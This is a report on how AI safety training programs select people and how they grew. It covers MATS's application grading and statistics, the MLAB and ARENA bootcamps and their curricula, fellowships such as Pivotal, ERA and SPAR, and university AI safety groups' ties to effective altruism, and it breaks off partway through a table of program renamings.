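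Most public information about selection in 2026 comes from MATS (2026), an unsigned set of 31 statistical analyses dated 10 May. It is on a separate site from the organisation's main one, but someone working at or for MATS evidently prepared it, because it uses application records, mentors' private ratings and the alumni survey, and includes recommendations for the next cohort. Its comments are less reliable than its tables. For example, one finding is that information from applications explains "at most" about 25% of the variation in how mentors later rated fellows, but the figure beside it for one cohort is 34%.

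Until this cohort, individual mentors or small teams had read most of the applications. MATS now does the first two rounds centrally:

1. Applicants describe their background and motivation and choose broad research areas. A language model removes those who clearly fall short.
2. A language model grades the remaining applications against set criteria. About 600 people go through to the last round.
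3. Applicants choose particular "streams", each of which is a research agenda led by one or more mentors. The streams rank their applicants, and MATS makes offers to those near the top.

Applicants may not use language models to write any of this unless a test allows it, and MATS may disqualify people who do.

The second round rewarded technical skill and experience. For people applying to do experimental work, research skills made up 50% of the grade, technical ability 35% and soft skills 15%. Within technical ability, machine learning engineering counted for half, software engineering for 30% and mathematics for 20%. MATS also multiplied the research score by 0.6 for people whose experience was far from the streams they had chosen. A biologist's research score of 80 out of 100, for example, would become 48, which would take 16 points off the overall grade, and many years in an effective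 altruist group would not make up for the loss.

Contacts in AI safety could still help. Among types of reference, one from an AI safety organisation was the best predictor that a stream would rank an applicant. This may be because such referees have seen the applicant do relevant work, or because mentors know and trust the referees. Either way, it favours people who are already partly inside the field.

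It is too early to tell whether central review finds better fellows. Mentors' average ratings of fellows stayed between 7.2 and 7.5 out of 10 from the sixth cohort to the ninth, even though MATS had centralised part of the selection process for the ninth. Scores on a standard coding test predicted who was admitted but had almost no relation to mentors' later ratings. The test may still be useful, because mentors rate only admitted fellows, most of whom had presumably done well on it.

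### How fast applications have grown

In September 2025, Kidd (2025) wrote in *Ryan Kidd's Quick takes* that applications to MATS were growing by 70% a year, and asked whether AI safety as a whole was growing that fast. The counts in MATS's *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* show slower growth over the last two years. Summer rounds attract more applicants than winter ones, so each round is best compared with the same season a year earlier.

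| Cohort | Completed applications | Change from a year earlier |
|---|---|---|
| 6.0 (summer 2024) | 1,184 | |
| 7.0 (winter 2024-25) | 878 | |
| 8.0 (summer 2025) | 1,454 | +23% |
| 9.0 (winter 2025-26) | 1,296 | +48% |
| 10.0 (summer 2026) | 2,210 | +52% |

Applications rose by 87% between summer 2024 and summer 2026, or about 37% a year. Combining each summer with the following winter gives a similar increase of 33%, from 2,062 applications in the first year to 2,750 in the second.

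Kidd's figure makes sense if the count starts earlier. Applicants rose from 461 in summer 2023 to 1,454 two years later, which is growth of 78% a year, or 69% if the period extends to summer 2026. Much of the increase came in one jump, from 429 applicants in winter 2023-24 to 1,184 the following summer, when MATS also took on many more mentors. Unfinished forms cannot account for the difference, since Kidd's 2024 slides, *AI Safety Fieldbuilding*, list 1,221 applications for that summer, only 37 more than the number completed. By January 2026 he was giving a range of 40% to 70% a year, "depending upon how you slice it", and growth in the recent counts is just below that range.

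Some of the latest growth in applications may have come from changes that MATS made rather than from greater interest in AI safety. It shortened the application form for summer 2026 so that most people could finish in an hour or two, whereas applicants in 2022 had to answer questions that the organisers called potentially hard. Kidd also said in January that MATS had only just begun to advertise, by sponsoring the machine learning conference NeurIPS and the podcast on which he was speaking.

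So applications are a poor guide to the size of the field, which Kidd estimated was growing by about 25% a year. Application counts will also become harder to compare. *MATS Autumn 2026 Fellowship* announced a move from two cohorts a year to three, which could spread the same applicants over more rounds or let more of them apply twice.

### Selecting for motivation

MATS has always looked for more than technical ability in applicants. In 2022, its ideal applicant strongly wanted a career in alignment and knew as much about the field as someone who had finished EA Cambridge's course. In winter 2023-24, it looked for applicants motivated to reduce catastrophic risk. Its website now lists strong motivation as a main requirement, along with technical aptitude, research potential or relevant operational experience. Previous experience in AI safety is "helpful but not required".

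MATS's *Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?* explains that the organisation wants people who are working on AI safety "for the right reasons". For summer 2026, MATS tried to measure this by asking applicants to rank a list of AI risks. It scored each applicant from 0 to 100 on how closely their ranking matched its own reference ranking. The paper compares these scores with what happened to the applicants.

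Among the fifth of applicants with the lowest scores, 3.8% (about 17 of 449) made it onto at least one stream's ranked list. The share rose to 5.3%, 8.4% and 10.5% in the middle three groups, and to 15.1% (about 64 of 423) in the group with the highest scores.

The analysis measures each predictor by its AUC, or area under the curve. This is the chance that a randomly chosen applicant whom a stream ranked had a higher score than a randomly chosen applicant whom no stream ranked, with ties counted as half. Random guessing would give 0.5 and a perfect predictor would give 1. The risk ranking had an AUC of 0.646, so it would put the applicant ranked by a stream ahead in about 65 out of 100 pairs.

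The number of types of AI safety activity that applicants had taken part in, such as courses and research programs, had an AUC of 0.525, barely better than chance. The length of their involvement had a higher AUC, 0.597, though only about 1,200 applicants gave a usable answer. According to the analysis, the count may perform poorly because a serious research project and a short course add the same amount to it. A fault in the form also mixed up the details about particular courses and programs, so it is hard to check whether some helped more than others.

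The risk ranking still mattered less than skill. The overall grade from the second round had an AUC of 0.82, though this is partly circular because MATS used the grade to decide who reached the streams. The risk ranking's association may be partly circular too. Much of its effect came before the last round, and if the early screening took applicants' answers into account, the screening itself produced some of the association. Among applicants for experimental work who reached the last round, the AUC fell to 0.612. Roughly a fifth of the people whom streams ranked came from the bottom two-fifths of scores, so a low score did not rule an applicant out.

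The meaning of the score is less clear, partly because the analysis does not include the reference order. If that order ranks extinction or loss of control above discrimination and unemployment, a high score means agreeing with priorities that effective altruists did a great deal to spread. A researcher who had worked on biased algorithms for ten years and ranked discrimination first would then score badly, even if they knew a lot about AI and were committed to making it safer.

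But people who share those priorities no longer always get them from the effective altruism movement. One MATS staff member turned to AI safety after hearing the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton speak in 2024, and another did so after reading *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario about the arrival of superhuman AI.

The score could also reflect knowledge. Introductory courses cover the usual arguments about which risks are worst, and anyone who reads the MATS website can guess which risks MATS worries about most. Kidd advises applicants to take a BlueDot course. He says some mentors would be put off by an applicant who did not know what "deceptive alignment" was (an AI behaving well in training to hide other goals). If the score mainly reflected what people learn in courses, the number of activities should also have predicted success, and it hardly did. This is only weak evidence against the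 explanation, because the number of activities was a crude measure. Kidd also says that selection does not currently put much weight on broad knowledge, mostly because mentors do not ask for it.

MATS most wants to find commitment in applicants, and a ranking of risks is weak evidence of it because making one requires no sacrifice. Giving up a job or spending months on an unpaid project would be stronger evidence. The analysis makes a similar point about the list of activities and suggests asking people what they have built, published or contributed.

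The question probably selects for agreement with MATS about what matters most. This gives an advantage to people who have spent time around effective altruism, and to anyone who has reached the same view some other way. MATS could measure this advantage by comparing the scores of applicants from effective altruist groups with those of equally skilled applicants from elsewhere. It could also check whether fellows with high scores are more likely to be working on AI safety a few years later. The analysis could not include this second check because the cohort had not yet produced any results.

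Some people at MATS want stricter filtering on commitment to AI safety, which Chris Ackerman argued for in a memo cited in the analysis. The analysis recommended keeping the risk question for the autumn 2026 cohort because it took little effort and worked as a screen. The question may work less well as applicants learn that their answers count, since the right order is easy to memorise.

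## Redwood Research's MLAB, ARENA and later bootcamps

In 2026, machine learning engineering counted for half of the technical score on MATS applications. Many people learn it at a bootcamp because reading and discussion do not teach it. Several AI safety bootcamps descend from the Machine Learning for Alignment Bootcamp (MLAB), which Redwood Research ran with Lightcone Infrastructure in January 2022.

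### Three weeks in Berkeley

Redwood and Lightcone looked for participants inside the effective altruism movement. In late 2021, Redwood Research wrote in *Apply to the ML for Alignment Bootcamp (MLAB) in Berkeley*, a post on the EA Forum, that the organisers expected to invite "about 20 technically talented effective altruists". They wanted students, young professionals, and people already established in alignment or effective altruism who needed to brush up their machine learning. They paid for travel, housing and food, and held the bootcamp at Constellation, a shared office for longtermist projects. Many more people applied than they could take, and 28 took part.

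The teaching method came from outside the movement. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood designed the curriculum with Ned Ruggeri, a co-founder of the coding school App Academy, where Shlegeris had been a student. Shlegeris thought people learned faster by writing many small programs than by reading papers or trying to replicate them in full, because they could soon tell whether a small program worked. Participants programmed in pairs for about eight hours a day, five or six days a week, and also had lectures and readings.

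In the first week, participants learned PyTorch, a programming library for neural networks, by writing a program that renders images. They then built an image-recognition network and loaded it with the weights of an already trained one (weights are the numbers a network learns in training). They also wrote a simple version of part of PyTorch, including backpropagation, the calculation of how much each weight contributed to an error. In the second week, they built the language models BERT and GPT-2 from scratch, trained them further on particular tasks, and tried out ways of examining how GPT-2 works inside. In the third week, they split the training of a model across several processors and studied reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards. An optional fourth week was for projects and conversations with alignment researchers.

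Little of the main curriculum was about alignment, which surprised some participants. Shlegeris said this was because alignment research on machine learning systems takes basically the same skills as other work on understanding them. He also thought the best curriculum for machine learning work outside Redwood would be "not that different". MLAB could therefore have trained engineers for any AI company, and Redwood relied on admissions to find people who would use the skills for safety.

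Applicants filled in a form, took online tests and spoke to one of the organisers. The second round was planned for August 2022, with about 40 places. On the EA Forum, Redwood Research's *Apply to the second ML for Alignment Bootcamp (MLAB 2) in Berkeley* said that selection would strongly favour people who wanted to work on alignment "or other parts of effective altruism". Redwood Research posted the same call on the Alignment Forum, but there the alternative to alignment was "leveraged-seeming plans to improve the future". The two phrases probably described much the same people, but the wording changed with the audience, as it did in BlueDot's accounts of its own origins. Someone who read only the Alignment Forum version would not have learned that effective altruists had an advantage.

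Redwood also used MLAB to hire. After the first round it hired three participants and three teaching assistants, and a fourth participant declined an offer to take an effective altruist job outside alignment. About two-thirds of the 28 participants were students who could not start work immediately, so Redwood had made offers to four of the roughly nine who could. Ryan Greenblatt, now one of Redwood's leaders, also arrived through MLAB. He had agreed to write teaching material and help teach, but Redwood soon moved him to research.

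### Why Redwood stopped

After the second MLAB, Redwood ran another program, REMIX, which brought in several dozen junior people to do interpretability research on the inner workings of neural networks. Shlegeris and Greenblatt recall in *The inaugural Redwood Research podcast* that Redwood was losing faith in this research at the time. The lab had developed a way to score explanations of what a model was doing, and explanations that researchers had considered good scored poorly. Greenblatt had studied how very small language models choose between "is" and "was", and had found that they used many overlapping rules of thumb, which he could not reduce to a simple description.

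Shlegeris spent REMIX's week-long break in December 2022 wondering whether interpretability deserved so much of Redwood's effort. He now thinks Redwood should not have worked on interpretability at all, and Greenblatt finds that view reasonable.

This change of direction is a likely reason Redwood did not continue MLAB, though the evidence is indirect. The bootcamp had been useful when Redwood was hiring engineers for a growing research program, but became much less so once Redwood doubted the program. Money may have mattered too, because FTX's charitable fund had awarded Redwood $6.6 million that never arrived. By early 2023 other people were running bootcamps from MLAB's material, so the training no longer depended on Redwood.

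### From MLAB to ARENA

Redwood did not make the material public in 2022, although several readers of its announcement asked for it. Organisers elsewhere presumably got it through personal contacts. Rio P announced a two-week version in Oxford, to run from 23 September to 7 October 2023 with just under ten participants and two or three teaching assistants. The first five days went from the image renderer to building a GPT model, followed by three days of interpretability and two of reinforcement learning. The organisers left out how to split a model's training across processors, which mostly matters to people who train very large models.

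Cambridge AI Safety Hub's *Apply to the Cambridge ML for Alignment Bootcamp (CaMLAB)* advertised a two-week bootcamp in spring 2023 and mentioned earlier ones in Cambridge, Berkeley and Boston. The organisers asked only for familiarity with Python and basic linear algebra, so the bootcamp was open to people at an earlier stage than Redwood's, which had wanted strong programmers with about a year of university mathematics.

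ML4Good, which began in France, has a looser connection to MLAB. A call for applications to the "Machine Learning For Good bootcamp in France" appeared on the EA Forum and LessWrong on 17 June 2022, six weeks after Redwood announced its second round. The call linked to Redwood's announcement, so the organisers knew of MLAB, and they recruited from some of the same readers. The link does not show that they used MLAB's exercises, so it is safer to regard ML4Good as a parallel effort than as a copy.

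The most influential successor was ARENA, the Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator. Its founder, Callum McDougall, attended the second MLAB and then quit his job to work on alignment full time. The first ARENA had only five full-time participants. The second lasted six weeks, from 22 May to 30 June 2023, in MATS's London office. Its curriculum drew on MLAB, a deep learning curriculum by the researcher Jacob Hilton, and lessons from the first round. It still had a separate chapter on training large models, but participants liked it less than the earlier chapters, and the organisers decided to move the essential parts elsewhere.

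McDougall taught throughout the third round, in early 2024. A new team ran the fourth, which had three times as many participants. ARENA now takes place at the London Initiative for Safe AI (LISA), a shared office. Coefficient Giving has supported ARENA.

| Round | Dates | Applications | Offers | Participants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | early 2024 | | | 11 |
| 4.0 | September–October 2024 | about 350 | 33 | 33 |
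| 5.0 | April–May 2025 | about 350 | 33 | 28 |
| 6.0 | September–October 2025 | about 280 | 31 | 27 |
| 7.0 | January–February 2026 | about 370 | 34 | 29 |
| 8.0 | May–June 2026 | 571 | 35 | 27 |

Some of these figures are uncertain. ARENA later said the fifth round had about 330 applications. The 29 participants in the seventh round include four whom ARENA had accepted based on earlier applications. ARENA reports 30 offers for the eighth round in one place and 35 in another. The higher number fits better, because eight people could not attend and 27 started. One of the 27 left before the end.

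Applications to ARENA were roughly flat until 2026, then rose by more than half in one round. The number of places hardly changed, so the share of applicants who received offers fell from about 9% in the seventh round to 6% in the eighth. That is close to the rate at MATS, although ARENA is meant to be an earlier and easier step. ARENA planned to take about 30 people again for its ninth round, in October and November 2026.

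### ARENA week by week

ARENA lasts five weeks. A typical day begins with a lecture, and then participants work through exercises in pairs, as participants did at MLAB. They fill in a short form every evening, and software uses their answers to pair people who work well together.

The first week is the part closest to MLAB. It covers PyTorch, backpropagation, image-recognition networks and the methods that adjust a network's weights during training. People who already know the basics of neural networks can skip it, but most participants attend, including 25 of the 27 in the eighth round.

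The next week covers interpretability and transformers, the type of neural network behind modern language models. Participants build their own GPT-2 and then learn to investigate how a model reaches its answers. In one exercise, they replicate a Redwood paper on "indirect object identification". GPT-2 usually continues the sentence "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with "Mary", and participants try to find out how it picks the right name.

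The model gives every possible next word a score, so participants can subtract the score for "John" from the score for "Mary". They then run the model on an altered sentence in which Mary gives the drink, so that the right answer is "John" and the difference becomes negative. Next they insert one component's output from the first run into the second and measure how far the difference moves back towards its original value.

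Suppose the difference is 3 for the original sentence and −3 for the altered one, and inserting one component's output raises it from −3 to 0. The component has then restored half of the original preference:

(0 − (−3)) / (3 − (−3)) = 0.5

Repeating this for each component shows which ones matter. Some detect that a name appears twice, some steer the model away from the repeated name, and others copy the remaining name into the answer. Path patching, a finer method, changes only what one component passes to another, so participants can trace how the components work together.

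Shlegeris had encouraged the paper's lead researcher to find "the biggest circuit ever" (a circuit is a set of components that together perform a task). He now thinks the result was useful partly because it showed that such explanations are less neat than researchers would like. ARENA still teaches the kind of research that Redwood came to doubt. In both 2026 rounds for which it has published results, more participants chose interpretability as their favourite part than anything else (15 of 29, then 9 of 26). One person in the later round asked whether it should get less time, given the industry's changing priorities. But the exercise also teaches people to change one thing at a time and measure the effect, which they will need to do in almost any experiment on a model.

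The next week covers reinforcement learning, in which agents learn by trying actions and receiving rewards. Participants write one kind of agent that estimates how much reward each action will bring, and another that becomes more likely to repeat actions that turned out better than expected. The second kind learns in small steps so that one lucky result does not change its behaviour too much. Participants then apply these ideas to language models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the reward reflects which answers people prefer. In 2026 ARENA added a method in which the reward comes from an automatic check, such as whether the answer to a mathematics problem is correct. Both methods can make models more capable as well as better behaved, so the week's skills are as valuable to an ordinary AI developer as to a safety researcher.

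ARENA's largest departure from MLAB is its week on evaluations, which are tests of what a model can do and how it tends to behave. ARENA added the week in 2024 because evaluations had become crucial to AI safety and the team knew of no good teaching material on them. Participants start with threat modelling, which means deciding which harm worries them and what a model would have to do to cause it. They then write a multiple-choice test, use language models to generate more questions, and run the test with Inspect, software from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI). They also build agents, which are models that can use tools and take several steps towards a goal, to see whether a model that answers questions harmlessly can do something dangerous when it can act.

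The first version had many bugs and spent too long on writing prompts by hand, so the team planned to focus more on agents and on the software for running tests. In 2026 ARENA added AI control, the study of how to prevent harm even from a model that is trying to cause it. Participants still find this week the easiest to learn alone. Those in the eighth round thought learning it alone would have taken them 1.3 weeks, compared with 3.3 weeks for reinforcement learning, and only one of the 26 named it their favourite. Some wanted more help telling a good evaluation from a bad one, including how to choose a baseline and when a difference is statistically significant. These skills are harder to teach through coding exercises, because code that runs without errors can still measure the wrong thing.

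Even so, the evaluations week may be the most useful for finding a job, because ARENA alumni have become engineers at Apollo Research, METR and UK AISI, which all evaluate models.

In the last week, participants do a research project, often replicating a paper or extending its results. Someone who enjoyed the exercise on names might use the same method to study another behaviour of GPT-2. Since 2025, the week has also included careers talks and conversations with alumni. A speaker from MATS gave one of the talks in the eighth round, and some alumni go on to MATS.

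ARENA asks participants how long they would have needed to learn everything without the program. In the eighth round, their average estimate was 9.6 weeks for the material ARENA taught in four. They had no way to check their estimates, and one said ARENA's main benefit was the structure and motivation to learn the material at all, rather than speed.

ARENA now devotes much more of its curriculum to safety-specific material than MLAB did. After the 2023 round, the organisers put off adding several safety topics, partly because good public teaching material might also help people make AI more powerful. They have since put the whole curriculum online, and in 2026 McDougall wrote a new chapter, "Alignment Science". Its five sets of exercises each take a day or two and cover subjects such as emergent misalignment and the reasoning that models write out before answering.

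### Choosing people who will work on safety

ARENA selects applicants mainly for technical aptitude, especially in programming, and for what it calls their "likelihood to pursue AI safety rather than general AI development". It acknowledges that it teaches skills useful for both. Applicants complete a form, a coding test and an online interview. ARENA pays for travel, accommodation and food but gives no stipend, so people with jobs may have to go without pay for a month or more.

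The first criterion is necessary because the curriculum does not determine what participants do afterwards. When the organisers published the results of the 2023 round, one reader commented that they seemed to have trained a group of potential capabilities researchers, who make AI more powerful. McDougall took the concern seriously, but said that all five people from the first round had gone on to work he was excited about. He said he would reconsider if a significant share of early participants were working on capabilities a year or more later.

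One participant from 2023 then replied that they might well take a capabilities job the next year. They preferred alignment and were applying to several labs, but had gone for months with little or no funding. They could easily have convinced an interviewer of their sincere wish to work on safety. Participants' later work also depends on which jobs and grants they can get, and the organisers cannot select for that.

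The criterion also favours people who are already involved in AI safety. For the fifth round, ARENA put a high value on "substantial engagement" with technical AI safety, and thought this might be why the intake had shifted from software engineers towards doctoral students. An engineer who became worried about AI last month may be just as committed as someone who has finished a BlueDot course and a research project, but has less evidence of it. ARENA keeps some details of its selection process private, so outsiders cannot tell how much weight prior engagement carries.

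ARENA's advertising also favours insiders. ARENA says it uses "relatively narrow channels", including the 80,000 Hours job board, AI safety groups on Slack and its own mailing list, to reach people who know something about the subject. It has also posted calls for applications on the EA Forum. Unlike MLAB's organisers, ARENA's don't ask for effective altruists, but they recruit in places where effective altruists are common. Someone who learns about AI safety at university or work has to find one of these channels before they can apply.

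ARENA's eighth round included many doctoral students from outside AI safety. Participants began less sure that AI safety was the right field for them than those in the previous round (an average of 7.4 out of 10, compared with 8.3), but their average had risen to 8.7 by the end. ARENA may therefore have changed more minds in this round, although people who have just spent five weeks among AI safety researchers are likely to feel enthusiastic.

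At the end of that round, 25 of the 26 remaining participants had a safety job lined up, were seeking one or planned to seek one. The six with confirmed jobs had all received their offers before ARENA began. These results suggest that ARENA is good at finding people who are heading into AI safety, but they are much weaker evidence of whether those people stay. A survey of everyone from the 2023 and 2024 rounds would better test the first criterion and McDougall's prediction that few would end up in capabilities work.

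### ARBOx and the reuse of ARENA's material

Because ARENA's exercises are public, other organisers can teach from them without writing their own curriculum. TARA, a part-time program, spreads them over 14 weeks, including a three-week project, so people who cannot leave their jobs can take part.

Oxford's 2023 bootcamp used MLAB's material, but its more recent one uses ARENA's. OAISI's *Alignment Research Bootcamp Oxford* describes ARBOx, a two-week bootcamp that Oxford's AI safety group scheduled for 30 June to 11 July 2025. Participants build the smallest version of GPT-2, replicate a paper or two, such as Redwood's on indirect object identification, and get a short introduction to reinforcement learning. They have lectures in the morning and program in pairs for the rest of the day. ARBOx has no week on evaluations, so its content is closer to that of the 2023 Oxford bootcamp than to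 that of the full ARENA.

OAISI looks for people who are new to interpretability but know some Python, linear algebra and AI safety. It gives BlueDot's AI Safety Fundamentals course as an example of suitable preparation. It particularly encourages Oxford students to apply, but also accepts people from elsewhere and provides them with accommodation. The description does not mention effective altruism. A participant could learn a Redwood method there, through exercises that came to Oxford by way of London, without knowing that Redwood first designed its bootcamp for effective altruists.

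## Student groups, existential risk initiatives and the renaming of programs

MATS began at a Stanford initiative, and others with almost the same name soon appeared in Switzerland and at Cambridge. Each started a paid summer research fellowship that now runs under a different name.

### From CHERI to Pivotal

The Swiss Existential Risk Initiative (CHERI) was a project of Effective Altruism Switzerland and the idea of a former director of that group, according to the EA Forum's *Swiss Existential Risk Initiative* page. CHERI wanted students, researchers and professors to work on global catastrophic risks, which include disasters short of extinction. Its fellowship was in its fourth round in 2024, so the first was in 2021 if it ran every summer.

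In 2024 CHERI became Pivotal Research and moved the fellowship to London. It said it changed its name because it no longer worked only in Switzerland. The director, Naomi Nederlof, became an adviser. Tobias Häberli, who had run CHERI's programs, took over with Tilman Räuker, a former research manager at the Cambridge fellowship.

One reader asked why Pivotal would leave a country with few such programs for a city that already had many. Pivotal replied that Switzerland's network of people working on these risks was too small. A fellowship could not build a large enough one by itself, because it ran for only part of the year and most fellows then left. Access to mentors mattered less, since Pivotal expected most mentors to meet their fellows online.

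The London program lasts nine weeks and has grown from one round a year to several. The 2024 round paid fellows £5,000. By the seventh cohort, from February to April 2026, the stipend was £6,000 to £8,000, according to an advertisement from Harvard career services. Pivotal Research planned for about 25 fellows in the summer 2026 round and offered up to six months of further funding for strong projects. It also added a separate fellowship on defence against biological threats. Tobias H announced on LessWrong that the next AI safety round will start on 18 January and last 15 weeks.

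### From CERI to ERA

Nandini Shiralkar set up the Cambridge fellowship while she was a student at Trinity College, according to the college's *Aspiring existential risk researchers complete summer fellowship programme*. The fellowship was part of the Cambridge Existential Risks Initiative (CERI), which dates from April 2021, and its fellows worked on AI, biosecurity, climate change and nuclear war. An EA Forum reader calculated from a survey of summer programs that 650 people had applied for 24 places in 2022. That is an acceptance rate of under 4%, lower than MATS's in 2026, although more than 60% of the 2022 fellows were undergraduates.

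On 13 December 2022 Shiralkar wrote in *Announcing ERA* that a new nonprofit, the Existential Risk Alliance (ERA), would now run the fellowship, while CERI would focus on being a student group. Shiralkar complained that people kept confusing CHERI, CERI, SERI, BERI and LERI, and hoped a new name would reach some people the old one had missed. One reader preferred to keep "Cambridge" in the name for its prestige, but ERA replied that it might want to run a similar program elsewhere. ERA still kept "Cambridge" in the fellowship's name for 2023, and the fellowship is still in Cambridge.

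Thirty-one fellows took part in summer 2023. Shiralkar's *Introducing the Insights of an ERA Forum Sequence* (2023) puts the total by the end of that summer at more than 60, so about 30 took part in 2021 and 2022, most of them probably in 2022.

ERA later dropped every subject except AI. When a reader asked why, ERA cited the AI researchers nearby, including those at Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence and in David Krueger's laboratory. It also thought that young researchers could have an impact more easily in AI than in established fields such as climate change or nuclear weapons. Four of the six former fellows whose careers it had featured worked on AI safety, though ERA admitted that this was little evidence about fellows in other fields.

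The program is now called the ERA:AI Fellowship. It lasts ten weeks and has tracks in technical safety, governance, and technical governance, such as ways to check that companies follow the rules. ERA has scheduled the next round for 18 January to 26 March 2027, and fellows can't also do Pivotal's program, which starts on the same day.

### SPAR

SPAR, the part-time program that organisers recommend before MATS, came from AI safety groups rather than an existential risk initiative. In spring 2023 the Berkeley AI Safety Initiative for Students (BASIS) asked researchers in the area for projects that students could help with, and 12 offered some. Stanford's AI safety group had already run a "Supervised Program in Alignment Research", and the Berkeley students borrowed its materials and name. Their report, BASIS's *Supervised Program for Alignment Research (SPAR)*, covers the first round in detail.

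Ninety-six people applied and mentors accepted 38. Berkeley students had an advantage because mentors saw their applications first. Mentors accepted 17 of the 34 Berkeley applicants and 21 of the 62 from elsewhere. Most projects required strong experience of deep learning or reinforcement learning, but not prior knowledge of AI safety. Participants without that knowledge had to take a student-led class on AI safety at the same time. Berkeley participants could earn university credit through the group's faculty adviser, the computer scientist Stuart Russell.

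SPAR's organisers did not apply for funding, partly because they had heard that similar student programs had been unable to get it. So SPAR began without a grant from an effective altruist funder, unlike MATS and the Cambridge and Swiss fellowships. It still relied on people those funders had supported, including four mentors who came from MATS.

SPAR then became a joint program of several universities' groups. In October 2024, during its fifth round, it moved to a new nonprofit, Kairos, which *Introducing Kairos* (Covarrubias and Topaz, 2024) described as an organisation for people early in their careers. In autumn 2025 SPAR had 309 participants in 55 countries, about eight times as many as in its first round, according to a copy of Kairos's home page.

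*SPAR Spring 2026* (Covarrubias and Topaz, 2025) advertised more than 130 projects and called the round the largest of any AI safety research fellowship. Participants work remotely for three months, usually 5 to 20 hours a week. About 58 projects were on alignment, evaluations and control, and 45 on policy and governance. Others covered security, biosecurity, philosophy and the welfare of AI systems. Mentors came from MIRI and Google DeepMind, but also from the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank. Applicants no longer need research experience, though some projects require particular skills.

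### How AI safety groups separated from EA groups

In early 2022, students who wanted to discuss AI safety often had to join an effective altruism group, which also covered poverty, animal welfare and pandemics. Organisers at Oxford and Harvard tried starting groups about AI alone.

The Oxford group began that January as part of OxAI, a student society for people interested in AI. Its organisers reported in *Establishing Oxford's AI Safety Student Group* (2022) that the arrangement had worked well, that they had reached many more technical students than earlier outreach about EA or longtermism had, and that it was "surprisingly easy" to interest people in AI safety without appealing to either. Nine talks drew between 24 and 73 people each, and 65 people signed up for the Cambridge course, AGI Safety Fundamentals. At least two people who had never come across AI safety or EA before that spring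 were at Redwood's bootcamp by the summer.

The organisers later wrote, without giving details, that their thinking had changed significantly and they no longer endorsed everything in the post. In summer 2024, OxAI's safety and governance team left the society to become the Oxford AI Safety Initiative (OAISI), which now runs the ARBOx bootcamp.

The Oxford group had avoided associating itself with EA in its publicity, but Open Philanthropy gave Catherine Brewer £10,540 to support the OxAI Safety Hub and filed the grant under "growing and empowering the EA community".

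Harvard's group grew more directly out of effective altruism. Organisers had spent a semester giving away copies of *The Precipice* and running reading groups and dinners about existential risk. In spring 2022 they individually invited people who seemed interested in AI safety to join a new Harvard AI Safety Team, and nearly all did. *Announcing the Harvard AI Safety Team* (2022) credits the earlier outreach with much of the group's success. Its reasons for having a separate group are a clearer mission, room for people with different motives, and a different way of presenting the subject. The new group talked a lot about research and little about existential risk.

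That autumn the Harvard group expanded together with a new group at MIT. Organisers advertised in advanced mathematics and computer science classes and asked members to message their friends. They presented alignment mainly as an interesting technical problem, according to *Update on Harvard AI Safety Team and MIT AI Alignment* (2022). More than 230 people applied for an introductory program, about 130 enrolled, and about 60 were still attending near the end. Many liked the material on interpretability best, but the organisers had put it in the seventh and eighth weeks, after many participants had left.

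Kuhan Jeyapragasan, the former president of Stanford Effective Altruism, helped run the MIT group and compared it with EA groups in *AI Safety Field Building vs. EA CB* (2023). MIT's AI safety programs had received about five times as many applications as its EA programs, with similar amounts of outreach. About two dozen winners of international competitions and students with serious research experience had taken part in the AI safety programs, but very few people with such backgrounds had taken part in the EA programs. Jeyapragasan thought the pattern was similar but less pronounced at Harvard, Stanford and Cambridge.

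These are an organiser's impressions, and no application counts support the ratio. They also come from a year in which ChatGPT appeared and EA was in the news for fraud, though Jeyapragasan thought the scandals had affected top students' opinion of EA much less than expected. Many students regarded FTX as a story about cryptocurrency. Oxford's experience in early 2022, before both events, supports the same conclusion.

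Some organisers wanted to keep EA groups alongside AI safety groups. Jessica McCurdy argued in *Where on the continuum of pure EA to pure AIS should you be* (2023) that the successful AI safety groups were about a year old, well funded, and run by unusually committed organisers at top universities. She thought later organisers might care less about the groups' original purpose. She added that EA groups had lasted longer and could supply AI safety groups with organisers who thought carefully about which problems mattered.

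Jeyapragasan expected that students would still meet effective altruists after the separation, and that some would come to agree with them, if effective altruists ran many of the groups and wrote much of what students read. The Boston groups fit this description. They adapted Richard Ngo's syllabus from the Cambridge course, and their retreats had guests from Redwood, Lightcone and Open Philanthropy as well as from OpenAI and Anthropic.

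Commenting on the Harvard and MIT update, an organiser at the University of Southern California wrote that many of the group's members remained unconvinced that AGI posed an existential risk. They preferred coding exercises to conceptual readings, so the organiser planned to add more about the risk. According to a comment on Jeyapragasan's post, few people at Carnegie Mellon attended both AI safety and EA events.

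The university route attracts students largely independently of effective altruism, but the people who built it had much closer ties to the movement. For example, a mathematician who joined the Harvard group after a classmate's message could accurately tell MATS that they had come through a university, and MATS would not learn from this that the group's first members came from existential risk outreach.

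### Who supports the groups now

The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) mentored organisers of EA groups, and during 2023 it tried including AI safety organisers too. It then hired Agustín Covarrubias to build an AI safety groups project that would later leave CEA. In *Strategic Vision for AIS Group Support*, Covarrubias (2023) planned to give the project its own name, logo and website because the existing program's public identity was "heavily focused on EA groups" and many future organisers might come from outside EA networks.

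The Fieldbuilder Support Program began inside CEA and moved to Kairos when Covarrubias and Topaz launched Kairos in 2024. Open Philanthropy was still paying many organisers directly at that point. In July 2025 it handed the funding of most university AI safety groups to Kairos, having earlier handed its funding of EA groups to CEA. Students in the two kinds of group now apply to different organisations for support.

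Kairos combined the money and the mentoring in the Pathfinder Fellowship (Covarrubias and Topaz, 2025, *Introducing the Pathfinder Fellowship*). The fellowship supported 65 organisers at 51 universities in 11 countries in autumn 2025, and took applications from both technical and policy groups for autumn 2026. The effective altruism movement's opportunities board still lists it as a way to increase "engagement with EA". Kairos had only three staff in January 2026 but has also taken over the Global Challenges Project, a series of workshops on AI safety and biosecurity.

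The Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative, which Jeyapragasan founded in 2022 with three other organisers, supports the Harvard and MIT groups. In October 2024 Open Philanthropy gave it $1.17 million for the two groups' operating costs, according to Good Ventures' *Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative* grant page. By then Harvard's group had become the AI Safety Student Team.

### The changes of name

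The table separates reasons that an organisation has given from those that its circumstances merely suggest.

| Earlier name | Later name | Date | Likely reason | Stated or inferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EA Cambridge, as organiser of the courses | BlueDot Impact | August 2022 | A separate organisation could concentrate on courses | Stated |
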